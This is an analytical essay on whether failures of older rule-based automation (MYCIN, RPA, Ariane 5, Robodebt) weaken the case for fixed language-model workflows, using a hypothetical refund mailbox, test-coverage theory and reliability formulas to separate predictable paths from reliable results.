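# Does the brittleness of rigid automation undercut the case for fixed language-model workflows?

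## What is the case for fixed workflows, and what is the objection?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own it can answer a question, summarize a contract or categorize a complaint. Most office jobs have several steps and require some access to a company's records, so developers write ordinary software around the model. They arrange this software in two main ways. In a fixed workflow, code written in advance determines which step comes next, though a language model may do the work within a step. In an agent loop, the model selects each action after receiving the result of the last one, and determines when to stop.

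Developers often hear that they should prefer a fixed workflow because it is more predictable. Older office automation was predictable too, and it failed on cases nobody had planned for. The question is whether that record counts against fixed workflows built on language models.

### Who decides the next step

The simplest way for a developer to use a language model is to call it once. The application sends a request, the model returns text, and the application decides what happens next, as described in *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. With tool calls, the model can also request actions. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as "look up an order", and describes the details each one needs. If the model's reply requests one in the agreed format, the application runs the function and can pass the result back,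 so the model never accesses the database directly.

An agent repeats that exchange in a loop. Anthropic describes the loop as asking the model what to do, running the tool, feeding the result back, and repeating. Developers usually add a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Control flow is the order in which a system's steps run and the rule that decides that order. In an agent loop, the model determines the control flow for each case as it runs, while in a fixed workflow the developer has already set it in code. Microsoft's developer documentation uses the same test to sort designs: "who should decide what happens next?"

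The current terms come from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). Before that, the word "agent" had no settled meaning, and Willison complained in a blog note, also titled *Building effective agents*, that most people who used the word assumed everyone else shared their definition. Anthropic defined workflows as systems that run models and tools "through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

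A workflow in this sense can have branches. In the pattern that Anthropic calls routing, a model classifies the input and the code sends it down one of several paths written in advance. The "orchestrator-workers" pattern is harder to classify, because a model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody defined in advance and hands them to other model calls. Anthropic counts this as a workflow, but on a strict reading, where code must decide every next step, it is at least partly an agent.

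Anthropic has since changed its advice, though it has mostly kept its definitions. In 2024 it told developers to find the simplest solution possible, and said that a single well-prepared model call was enough for many applications. For tasks that needed more, it recommended workflows for well-defined work and agents for problems whose steps nobody could predict. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) also favors simplicity, but it advises developers to try the whole pipeline as one agent first, with the steps written into its instructions, and to split it into a workflow only if the single agent can't handle the task reliably. Both articles draw on Anthropic's work with customers, and neither reports a trial of workflows against agents on the same tasks, so the change is mainly evidence of what one vendor now believes about its models.

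The meaning of "workflow" has also changed. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic now uses "dynamic workflow" for a script that the model writes for the task at hand and that ordinary code then runs. The plan is in code, as it was in 2024, but no developer wrote it in advance. The case for fixed workflows concerns the older kind, in which people design the steps before the system handles real tasks.

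### The argument for fixing the path

In 2024, Anthropic claimed that workflows offer "predictability and consistency for well-defined tasks". People who repeat this advice tend to leave out "for well-defined tasks". Anthropic also warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, since a mistake at one step affects the next decision. It recommended testing agents extensively in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside damage.

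A later white paper, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, gives a fuller version. With predetermined control flow, a company can map the entire process, estimate what it will cost to run, and find a fault by examining the stage where it occurred. The white paper recommends such workflows for document approvals and compliance checks, where regulators want a clear trail. Put as an argument, the case runs like this:

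1. Program code fixes the path, the sequence of steps taken on a run, before any case arrives.
2. The developers therefore know in advance how the system will behave.
3. Because they know how it will behave, they can test it before release and audit it afterwards.
4. A system that people have tested and can audit gives safer results.

A fixed workflow can take only the actions its code includes, so if no step closes customer accounts, no email can get one closed. The code can also guarantee the order of steps, such as checking eligibility before making a payment. Separate stages make testing easier because a developer can feed known inputs to one stage and inspect the output, and can put an automatic check, which Anthropic calls a gate, between stages. By contrast, an agent may take a different route each time it meets the same request, and Anthropic says that developers then need a record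 of the model's decisions and the information behind them to explain a failure.

Anthropic also argues, separately from predictability, that dividing a job into smaller model calls makes each call easier, which can raise accuracy but adds some delay. If this holds for a given task, it is a direct reason to expect better results from a workflow.

The main argument is weak at its second step, because "how the system will behave" can mean either which steps the system will take or what outcomes it will produce. Fixing the path determines only the steps.

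### A refund mailbox

A hypothetical online shop receives refund requests by email, and its developers build a fixed workflow of five steps to handle them. A language model classifies each email, and if it is a refund request, the model extracts the order number. Code then looks up the order and applies the shop's rule, which allows a refund within 30 days of delivery. Finally, the model writes a reply.

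A customer writes that orders 1041 and 1058 arrived broken and asks for a refund on both, but the developers designed the extraction step to record only one order number.

| Step | Who does the work | Outcome for this email | Check at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the email | Language model | Refund request | Category is on the list: pass |
| Extract the order number | Language model | 1041 | Four digits: pass |
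| Look up the order | Program code | Delivered nine days ago | Record exists: pass |
| Apply the refund rule | Program code | Refund for 1041 | Within 30 days: pass |
| Reply | Language model | Message confirming a refund for 1041 | Email sent: pass |

The customer gets half of what the shop owes her, and the shop's log records the request as successful. This is a silent failure, a wrong result delivered without any warning. She may notice that the reply mentions only one order and write again, but the shop's software still won't have detected the fault. The workflow followed exactly the path that the developers predicted. If they had tested it on a thousand emails about single orders, it could have passed every test. It is also consistent, so the next customer with two broken orders will also get one refund, as long as the extraction step behaves the same way.

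The objection generalizes from cases of this kind:

1. Designers choose a path to suit the cases they have in mind.
2. Real inputs include cases they did not have in mind. (The share that they did anticipate is the design's coverage.)
3. On an unforeseen input, the code still runs one of the paths it contains, because it has no others.
4. Each step can then succeed by its own check while the final outcome is wrong.
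5. So a known path does not give the developers known results, and tests built from foreseen cases will not reveal the gap.

The objection is that knowing a workflow's steps in advance doesn't make its results safe. It draws on the history of expert systems and scripted office software, which also followed known paths to wrong results. The objection is compatible with the first step of the argument for workflows and with the claim that companies can audit them, since an auditor who rereads the customer's email beside the log will see what happened.

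How much this matters to a given shop depends on how often such emails arrive, which neither argument establishes. If one email in fifty thousand concerns two orders, the owner may be content to refund the second by hand when the customer complains, but at one in fifty the workflow is causing a serious problem. The objection also doesn't show that an agent would do better. An agent might look up both orders and refund both, or it might stop after the first, or refund an order that the rule excludes.

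Anthropic grants part of this in its white paper, acknowledging that sequential workflows are predictable but less flexible on edge cases and novel scenarios. But calling the problem a lack of flexibility understates it. That suggests a system that will decline an odd request or handle it clumsily, whereas the refund mailbox handled one smoothly and got it wrong.

The case for fixed workflows is also restricted to well-defined tasks, and it is not obvious that refunds qualify. In 2024, Anthropic used refund requests as an example of mail that a routing workflow can send to a separate process. But an appendix to the same article calls customer support, including issuing refunds, a natural fit for more open-ended agents, and the later white paper assigns processing returns to single agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists refund approval among the decisions that call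 for an agent's judgment, and adds that for work without such features "a deterministic solution may suffice".

The disagreement is understandable because "well-defined" has two possible meanings. If it means that the designers have foreseen every kind of case, the claim for workflows holds, but hardly anyone can know in advance that a real mailbox meets that condition. If it means only that the steps are clear and the rule is written down, the refund mailbox easily qualifies, but the objection fully applies to it.

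### How common fixed workflows are

Many companies have chosen structured workflows anyway. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 systems and a survey of practitioners between April and November 2025. Its definition of "agent" covers software that combines a language model with tools to carry out multi-step tasks, so its figures include fixed workflows.

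Of the 20 case studies, 16 used structured workflows in which people had set the sequence of tasks beforehand. One system, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. The model works by itself only within each task. Only one case allowed unconstrained exploration, in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks. The interviewed teams said they limited autonomy on purpose, to keep control and to let human experts oversee the work.

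In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. The 68% covers more than fixed workflows, since it would include an agent loop that chooses its own actions and pauses for approval after eight of them. The 16 out of 20 may also include systems that aren't fixed workflows, because the structured designs that Pan and colleagues describe include single agents that fetch information through tool calls.

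The study used a convenience sample. For the interviews, the researchers started with teams at large technology companies in their own professional network, then let early findings guide whom they approached next (snowball sampling). They distributed the survey through a Berkeley summit and online course, a meetup and social media. It drew 306 valid responses, and they kept the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot phase. Respondents could skip questions, and 60 answered the one about steps. Pan and colleagues say the results are better read as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work than as fixed estimates of prevalence. The figures also describe practice in 2025, when teams were building on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

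Even a perfect census would not show that structured workflows are reliable. All 86 systems had already reached users or a pilot, so the study cannot show whether workflows or agent loops fail more often before that stage. Teams may also prefer workflows for reasons that have little to do with correct outcomes, such as ease of debugging or similarity to their existing business process. Most teams also lack the measurements needed to judge reliability. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams evaluated their systems without a benchmark set (test cases with known right answers), and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and trials of one version against another. In the survey, 39% had compared their system with a non-agentic alternative such as existing software or human work.

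Reliability was still the leading complaint. Of the 29 respondents who ranked their difficulties, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, robustness and scale. A recurring problem in the interviews was incomplete test coverage, which left teams dependent on expert review. People check the outputs in 74% of the systems whose developers answered the question about evaluation. A reviewer with the customer's email open might well have caught the missing refund, so the reliability of these systems in use depends on both the software and its reviewers. Pan and colleagues give no figure for the software alone.

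## How did earlier rule-based automation fail on unforeseen inputs?

The refund mailbox is hypothetical, but the objection it illustrates is based on real systems. The oldest of these are expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied hand-written rules taken from specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on which antibiotics to give for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

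### How an if-then system reaches a conclusion

Each rule in such a program has a pattern and an action. The program also keeps a database of facts about the current case, most of which come from the user's answers to its questions. It takes a rule and compares the pattern with the facts. If they match, it carries out the action, which may add a fact, ask another question or make a recommendation. If they don't match, it tries another rule. Two simplified rules of MYCIN's sort show how one conclusion leads to the next:

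1. If an organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and gives a negative result in the Gram stain (a standard laboratory test), record that it may be *Bacteroides*.
2. If an organism in the blood may be *Bacteroides*, recommend a drug that is effective against *Bacteroides*.

A physician enters the laboratory results and the site of the infection. The first rule matches and adds a fact to the database, which makes the second rule match. Neither rule includes the patient's age. If age affects the choice of drug, someone has to write a rule for it, because the program has no other knowledge.

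MYCIN was predictable in that the same answers always produced the same advice. Because the facts of the case determined which rules applied, it was more like a workflow with many branches than like the five-step refund mailbox, though people had still written every branch beforehand.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) used MYCIN to argue that expert systems lacked common sense. He called them "brittle", by which he meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognize their own limitations.

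McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera. If a user tells MYCIN that the patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy presumed that the drug would kill the bacteria, but thought the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended. Cholera kills through dehydration, so the urgent treatment is to replace the lost fluid.

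The program went wrong even though it had a rule for every input it received. McCarthy listed what its variables could stand for: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The list did not include illness or death. The patient was not really an object in the program either. It collected many details about him but could not compare him with anyone else. No rule could therefore compare the length of the treatment with the time he had left to live.

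MYCIN responded differently to bacteria missing from its vocabulary. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease and the bacteria that cause it only after MYCIN was finished. When a user entered a new bacterium, the program replied "unrecognized response", and the physician knew at once that it could not help. With cholera, MYCIN had the names of the organism and the site and lacked only the knowledge connecting them to a dying patient, so it gave confident advice. MYCIN could catch unknown words because its users typed only single words or standard phrases, a protection that a language model reading free text does not have.

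The cholera case was a hypothetical test of MYCIN, and no patient was harmed. MYCIN never went into production use, and it wasn't built to handle intestinal cholera. McCarthy had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958, and he chose a vivid example to make his point. He also reported that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases working under the same conditions.

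McCarthy asked experts in the field whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers. Some thought so, if someone kept it current with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limitations. McCarthy noticed that the disagreement was partly about the doctors, since a physician who understands those limitations will see that the diarrhea needs treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it.

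Adding a rule about cholera would fix the advice for cholera but leave every other gap. In his 1986 paper *Escaping Brittleness*, John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms, argued that people write rules for the situations they expect, so a person has to revise the rules when circumstances shift even slightly. He wanted systems that generate and test their own rules. In his design, rules compete, a rule gains strength when it contributes to a rewarded result, and the program recombines strong rules to make new candidates.

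Holland's diagnosis applies to the refund mailbox because its designers wrote the extraction step for the emails they expected. His remedy would help only if the system received some signal that it had gone wrong. The shop's log records the half-refund as a success, so a system that learned from the log would strengthen the faulty step.

### People as the safety net

McCarthy relied on a physician to catch the bad advice, and companies that automate office work often rely on a reviewer to do the same. Two studies looked at how well people catch such errors.

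For their 1987 paper, *Human interaction with an "intelligent" machine*, Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. As was standard at the time, the program selected each check, and the technician served mainly as a source of data, making the check and reporting the result. But technicians met situations beyond the program's competence, special conditions, and instructions that left out necessary details, and they also had to recover from errors. This took considerable knowledge of the equipment and active problem-solving, neither of which the design had assigned to them. Crediting the repairs to the program's rules would therefore have overstated how reliable the rules were.

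The technicians could see the gaps they had to fill, but a gap is harder to notice when the computer offers a complete and plausible answer. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, studied that situation with 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who help plan flights from the ground. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) gives the fullest account of the pilots' results.

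The pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute aircraft that had run into bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned them to three versions of a planning tool, ten pilots to each. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. The constraints version could also search for the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both features and also proposed a route as soon as the case began. Every pilot worked through the same four cases.

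The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. Layton and colleagues had picked it because they knew the computer would do badly. Its search made no allowance for error in the weather forecast, and when told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it chose an eastern route between two severe storms. A western route was better because summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have grown together.

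| Version of the tool | Took the poor eastern route (case 3) | Worked out more than one class of route in detail (case 3) | Took the slower southern route (case 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | At most 1 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | None |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on a study of pilots for NASA, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". Four pilots accepted the amendment with that design, compared with one in the other group. With groups of ten, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided), so the count alone is weak evidence that the design's automatic suggestion did harm.

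The pilots' recorded spoken reasoning shows that nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out other kinds of route as well, so they did not simply defer to the computer. Several generated the western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then fell back on the computer's eastern route without examining the storms on either side of it as closely. One of them said in the debriefing that he actually preferred the western route. But a pilot in the sketching group also chose the eastern route, with no suggestion from the computer, by picking one waypoint at a time and never comparing whole routes.

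Something similar happened in the first case, where the computer's route was reasonable but passed close to a storm. In each group that was given computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots chose this one, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Six of the sketchers chose a path farther from the storm. To draw a route leg by leg, they had to zoom in on the map where the route turned near the storm, and there they began to consider that the forecast might be wrong. The other pilots mostly looked at a finished route on a national map. Layton and colleagues admitted that they had not foreseen this effect.

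The computer also prevented mistakes. In the second case, most of the pilots who chose the southern detours had to sketch their own routes. Those detours used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. Three of the pilots who sketched routes had never looked at the winds. In the Texas case, one pilot sketched a route all the way around the storms to the east, which used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Every plan pilots chose in the other three cases was acceptable. A company that removed the suggestions to guard against the rare bad one would give up better routes on ordinary days.

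The timing of a suggestion may matter as much as whether people see one at all. Smith and colleagues concluded that a recommendation that arrives while someone is still working out the problem can change how that person reads the situation and judges the alternatives. *Weasel*, a paper by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder on a tool for military planners, reports that the 1997 study also found that the harm appeared smaller when people explored the problem before they saw the computer's answer. An employee who opens the refund mailbox's draft reply before the customer's email is in much the same position as the automatic group. Many deployed language-model systems depend on reviewers, and the flight-planning results are a reason to ask what those reviewers look at first.

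### When a screen changes

Robotic process automation, or RPA, is software that repeats scripted clicks and keystrokes in existing applications. Companies use it to copy data between programs that have no other connection. Developers can have the script find each button or field by a recorded screen position, an image, a nearby label, or a selector, which describes the element by properties such as its name, its type and its place in the structure of the window.

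Each method depends on some feature of the screen staying the same. Suppose a script copies the amount due from a supplier's web page into a payment system, using a selector that looks for a box named "Amount due". If the supplier renames the box "Balance", the script finds no match, times out and reports an error. Payments stop until someone repairs the selector. The stoppage may be expensive, but the accounts staff know about it.

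Suppose instead that the selector picks the third box on the page. This version still works if the box is renamed, but it fails if the supplier adds a discount box higher up the page. The discount becomes the third box and the amount due becomes the fourth, so the script reads a $40 discount instead of a $960 bill and pays $40. The value is a positive number in the right format, so it passes a simple check, and the script repeats the error on every later payment until a supplier complains. A selector that used both name and position would stop the script whether the box was renamed or moved, but harmless changes would also interrupt it more often.

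In a 2018 editorial on RPA in *Business & Information Systems Engineering*, Wil van der Aalst, Martin Bichler and Armin Heinzl warned that a software robot could make wrong decisions after its surroundings changed, and that nobody might notice for some time. They didn't estimate how often this happens.

The most often repeated figure about RPA is that 30% to 50% of first projects fail. It comes from the experience of EY, a consultancy that sells help with such projects. The figure counts disappointing projects, which may have saved too little or automated the wrong task, and does not measure how often a working script reads the wrong field. There appears to be no sound published rate for that, and one would be hard to obtain because a script's log records a misread field as a normal run.

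### Ariane 5 flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency set up an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, and the board reported the following month.

The board traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's position and motion. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One of its routines converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 4 never exceeded that limit. Ariane 5 followed a different path after lift-off and built up horizontal velocity much faster, so the number became too large and the conversion failed.

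The programmers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they judged that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range, and because they wanted to limit the load on the processor. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but the unit's requirements didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody checked the reasoning against it. On Ariane 5, the routine did nothing useful after lift-off.

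The rocket carried a backup unit, but it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then shut down and sent out diagnostic data, as its designers had specified for a fault. The rocket's main computer interpreted those data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The main unit had detected its error and stopped, much like the script that cannot find a renamed box. The computer behaved like the script that reads the discount. Its designers had made no provision for a message that was not a measurement, so it couldn't recognize the error signal, and the signal didn't protect the rocket.

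As the objection predicts, tests that assumed Ariane 4's flight path could not have exposed the fault. But the inquiry board concluded that a test of the unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed it, and the project had the means to run one. The new conditions were in the rocket's flight plan and were unforeseen only in the sense that no one had connected them with the old code.

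### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. Benefit recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks, because the law based each fortnight's payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two disagreed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system could calculate a debt from the average. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes examined the scheme and reported in July 2023.

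Someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13 has an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If she correctly reported zero for each fortnight without work, the average makes it appear that she concealed A$1,000 each time.

The size of the debt depends on the payment rule. For example, a benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. If she claimed it only while she was out of work, she was entitled to the full A$500 and received it. But the system, assuming she earned A$1,000 a fortnight, would reduce her entitlement by half of A$900, to A$50. It would then calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owed nothing.

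For someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would equal the true figure, so test cases with steady earners would have passed. But people who claim unemployment benefits often move in and out of work, so anyone who knew the system would have expected irregular earnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. The royal commission found the scheme neither fair nor legal. By the time it ended, it had raised debts against more than 400,000 people.

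### Which cases support the objection

The objection concerns inputs that designers did not plan for, either because they had not thought of them or because the surroundings changed after they finished. Some of these cases fit that description better than others.

| Case | Source of the failure | How it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN and cholera | Unforeseen input | Plausible advice, no warning |
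| MYCIN and new bacteria | Changed surroundings | "Unrecognized response" |
| Flight planner and Texas storms | Unforeseen input, though the experimenters knew of the gap | Plausible route, no warning |
| RPA script and a renamed box | Changed surroundings | Error, and the script stops |
| RPA script and an added box | Changed surroundings | Wrong payment, no warning |
| Ariane 5 flight 501 | Changed surroundings | Error detected, then misread by the next component |
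| Robodebt | Rule wrong from the start | Debt notice, no warning from the system |

Robodebt is the most harmful of these cases but the least relevant to the present question. The problem was known before the scheme began, and a clerk applying the same averaging rule by hand, or a language-model agent instructed to follow it, would have calculated the same false debt. Automation allowed the scheme to repeat one mistake across hundreds of thousands of people without staff checking the payslips in each case, and the people who received the notices had to prove the mistake. That is a good reason to review a rule carefully before automating it, whether a workflow or an agent will carry it out.

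The other cases support the objection, some more strongly than others. Ariane is the best documented, because an official inquiry traced each step of how code that had worked for years failed on values outside the range its programmers had assumed. The flight planner's weakness was also present from the beginning, since its search never allowed for uncertain forecasts. It still counts as a failure on unforeseen inputs because the method gave reasonable routes in the other cases and failed when the weather was volatile. The RPA examples, like the refund mailbox, are hypothetical, so they illustrate how such a failure happens but are not observed cases.

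### What the record leaves out

A defender of fixed workflows can accept all of this and still object that the examples are a biased sample. Royal commissions and inquiry boards investigate failures, so they don't report on a payroll program that pays everyone correctly for 20 years, or on the Ariane 4 flights in which the same conversion routine worked.

The reply is right that this evidence doesn't show how often automation failed. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases, and the historical record gives at best the number of failures. If a shop finds 40 wrong refunds, the rate is 5% if it handled 800 requests and 0.01% if it handled 400,000. The experiments don't provide a rate for ordinary use either. The flight planner did badly in one case out of four because Layton and colleagues included one such case, so the 25% doesn't indicate how often it would do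 badly in a normal month of flying.

The record also omits failures, which makes rigid automation look better than it was. A silent failure is recorded only if someone notices it, so if a customer never checks an incorrect refund, the error may go unrecorded. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the failures they do find. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about the operators of automated plants, observed that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that people who have collected data on these errors are reluctant to publish them. Because the record omits most of the successes and an unknown share of the failures, it can't show on its own whether rigid automation was better or worse than it appears.

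Formal evaluations count every case, but usually include only the kinds of cases the designers had in mind. MYCIN's scores against physicians give a real success rate for the infections it was built to treat, but no information about cholera. Stories of failure cover unforeseen cases, but don't include the total number of cases needed to calculate a failure rate. To learn how often the refund mailbox workflow makes errors, the shop would have to draw a random sample of real emails, including the odd ones, and have someone decide what each customer was owed before looking at what the workflow did.

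## Why does a predictable path not ensure a reliable result?

The developers of the refund mailbox know its path from the code, but they can't learn from the code how often its refunds are right, however closely they study it.

Path predictability is how well someone can state the sequence of steps before a run begins. A workflow without branches has only one path. If a workflow has branches, its developers can list the possible paths, but the path a given email takes depends on its contents and on how the model classifies it. With an agent loop, the developers may know only which tools the model can use and how many rounds it can take.

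Result reliability is the probability that the outcome is correct for a case picked at random from those that arrive, so it depends on the cases as well as the system. Two shops could run identical refund software with different result reliability because one sells single lamps and the other sells furniture that people order in several parts.

A system can have either property without the other:

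| | Reliable result | Unreliable result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable path | A cash machine that checks the card, the PIN and the balance, then pays out | The refund mailbox, at a shop where many customers return two orders at once |
| Unpredictable path | A sorting program that makes random choices | An agent loop that searches the web for a supplier's bank details and accepts the first plausible page |

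Randomized quicksort, a sorting program, picks an item from the list at random, puts smaller items before it and larger items after it, and then does the same with each part. Two runs on the same list can make different comparisons, so nobody can write out the steps beforehand. Every possible choice still leads to a sorted list, and programmers can prove this without knowing which choices the program will make.

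### Eight paths and any number of emails

Suppose the shop's workflow puts every refund request through three yes/no checks. It checks whether the customer attached a photo, whether the order arrived within the last 30 days, and whether it cost more than $100. Each check doubles the number of paths, so there are eight. The developers can write a test email for each path and check that the workflow handles all eight correctly.

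*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines path coverage as the requirement that tests execute every path from a program's entry to its exit. This differs from a design's coverage of real cases, because tests can execute every path in a workflow that has no suitable path for much of the mail it receives.

One reason is that the same path can give the right answer for one input and the wrong answer for another. Suppose the code that counts the days since delivery treats every month as 30 days. An order arrives on July 1 and the customer writes on August 1, 31 days later. The code counts 30 days and approves a refund that the rule excludes. A test email sent nine days after delivery follows the same path and gets the correct result.

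Testing every path also can't reveal that a path is missing. Ian Sommerville (2008) notes in *Path testing* that many bugs arise because programmers forgot to include some processing, so there is no path to execute. The refund mailbox has this kind of bug because it has no branch for a second order.

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. Their proof needs a rule for choosing tests under which the program either passes every set of tests that follows the rule or fails every one. For every error in the program, at least one of those sets must also expose it. A single passing set is then enough to show that the program has no errors. But no computable rule meets both conditions, a result that Zhu and colleagues credit to William Howden in 1976.

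The shop can still estimate the error rate by testing the workflow on a random sample of real emails. If it checks 300 and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. If it checks only eight and finds no mistakes, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 31%. Even that limit doesn't apply to the developers' test, because they chose their eight emails to fit the paths they already knew about instead of drawing them at random.

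Fixed paths still make testing easier. In a lecture on *Path coverage* (2016), Gregory Gay describes a program whose loop can repeat up to 20 times. Covering every path would take about 3.7 quadrillion tests, or 116,000 years at a thousand tests a second. Similarly, an agent loop with five tools and a limit of ten rounds has more than 12 million possible sequences of tool calls, not counting the different requests it can send to each tool. The shop's developers, by contrast, can run all eight paths of their workflow in a morning and confirm that the steps run in the intended order.

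### Consistent and wrong

Anthropic originally claimed that workflows offer both predictability and consistency. But a system can be consistent without being correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a formula, one of the study's twelve measures. The study found much smaller gains in reliability than in accuracy across 15 models.

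The researchers give a system the same task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, *p*. Outcome consistency is the average, over all *T* tasks, of (2*p* − 1)²:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2*p* − 1)²

The expression comes from the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), of a result that can only be success or failure. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 gives a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 makes a high score mean high consistency. This gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

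A task scores 1 if it succeeds on every run or fails on every run. If the refund mailbox always extracts only one order number, it fails on every email about two orders and still scores 1 on them. An agent that refunded both orders in four runs out of five would score 0.36 on the same emails, although its customers would be much better off.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately designed outcome consistency to be independent of accuracy, so it can distinguish between systems that are equally accurate. Suppose one system always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, while another succeeds in three runs out of five on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first has an outcome consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. A workflow can therefore be consistent without usually being right.

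The same researchers measure consistency of the path separately, by checking whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions and take them in the same order. A workflow without branches would score perfectly on both measures, but its outcomes might still differ because a model's output within a step can vary. Developers can set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, but even at zero, rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the servers can change the answer.

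Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in yet another sense: "Can the system recognize when it is likely to fail?" They ask the system how confident it is and compare its answer with the outcome. A well-calibrated system is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. They also check whether the system tends to report higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails.

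A fixed path provides none of this. The refund mailbox's log marks every completed request as successful, which amounts to assigning each one 100% confidence. If 97% of the outcomes are right, that confidence is only three percentage points too high, which is fairly good calibration. But the wrong 3% have the same mark as the rest, so the shop can't use the log to find them.

### How much coverage a workflow needs

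How much the gap between path and result matters depends largely on how many unforeseen cases arrive. Let *c* be the workflow's coverage, *a* its accuracy on the cases its designers anticipated, and *b* its accuracy on all the others. Out of 1,000 emails, the designers anticipated 1,000*c*, and the workflow handles a share *a* of those correctly. It handles a share *b* of the remaining 1,000(1 − *c*) correctly. Adding the two groups of correct outcomes and dividing by 1,000 gives the result reliability:

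R = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*b*

A system is brittle if its *b* is far below its *a*. The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works. In both columns, "anticipated" means anticipated by the workflow's designers, so the workflow and the agent face the same mail.

| | Workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on anticipated cases (*a*) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy on the rest (*b*) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
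| Result reliability at *c* = 0.98 | 0.972 | 0.953 |
| Result reliability at *c* = 0.943 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Result reliability at *c* = 0.90 | 0.901 | 0.924 |

R is 0.10 + 0.89*c* for the workflow and 0.60 + 0.36*c* for the agent. They are equal when *c* is 0.50/0.53, or about 0.943. Compared with the agent, the workflow gains 0.03 on each anticipated case and loses 0.50 on each unforeseen one, so it takes about 17 anticipated cases to offset one unforeseen case.

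Even when the workflow is ahead, most of its errors come from the few emails that nobody anticipated. At 98% coverage, it makes about 28 errors per 1,000 emails, and 18 of those come from the 20 unanticipated emails.

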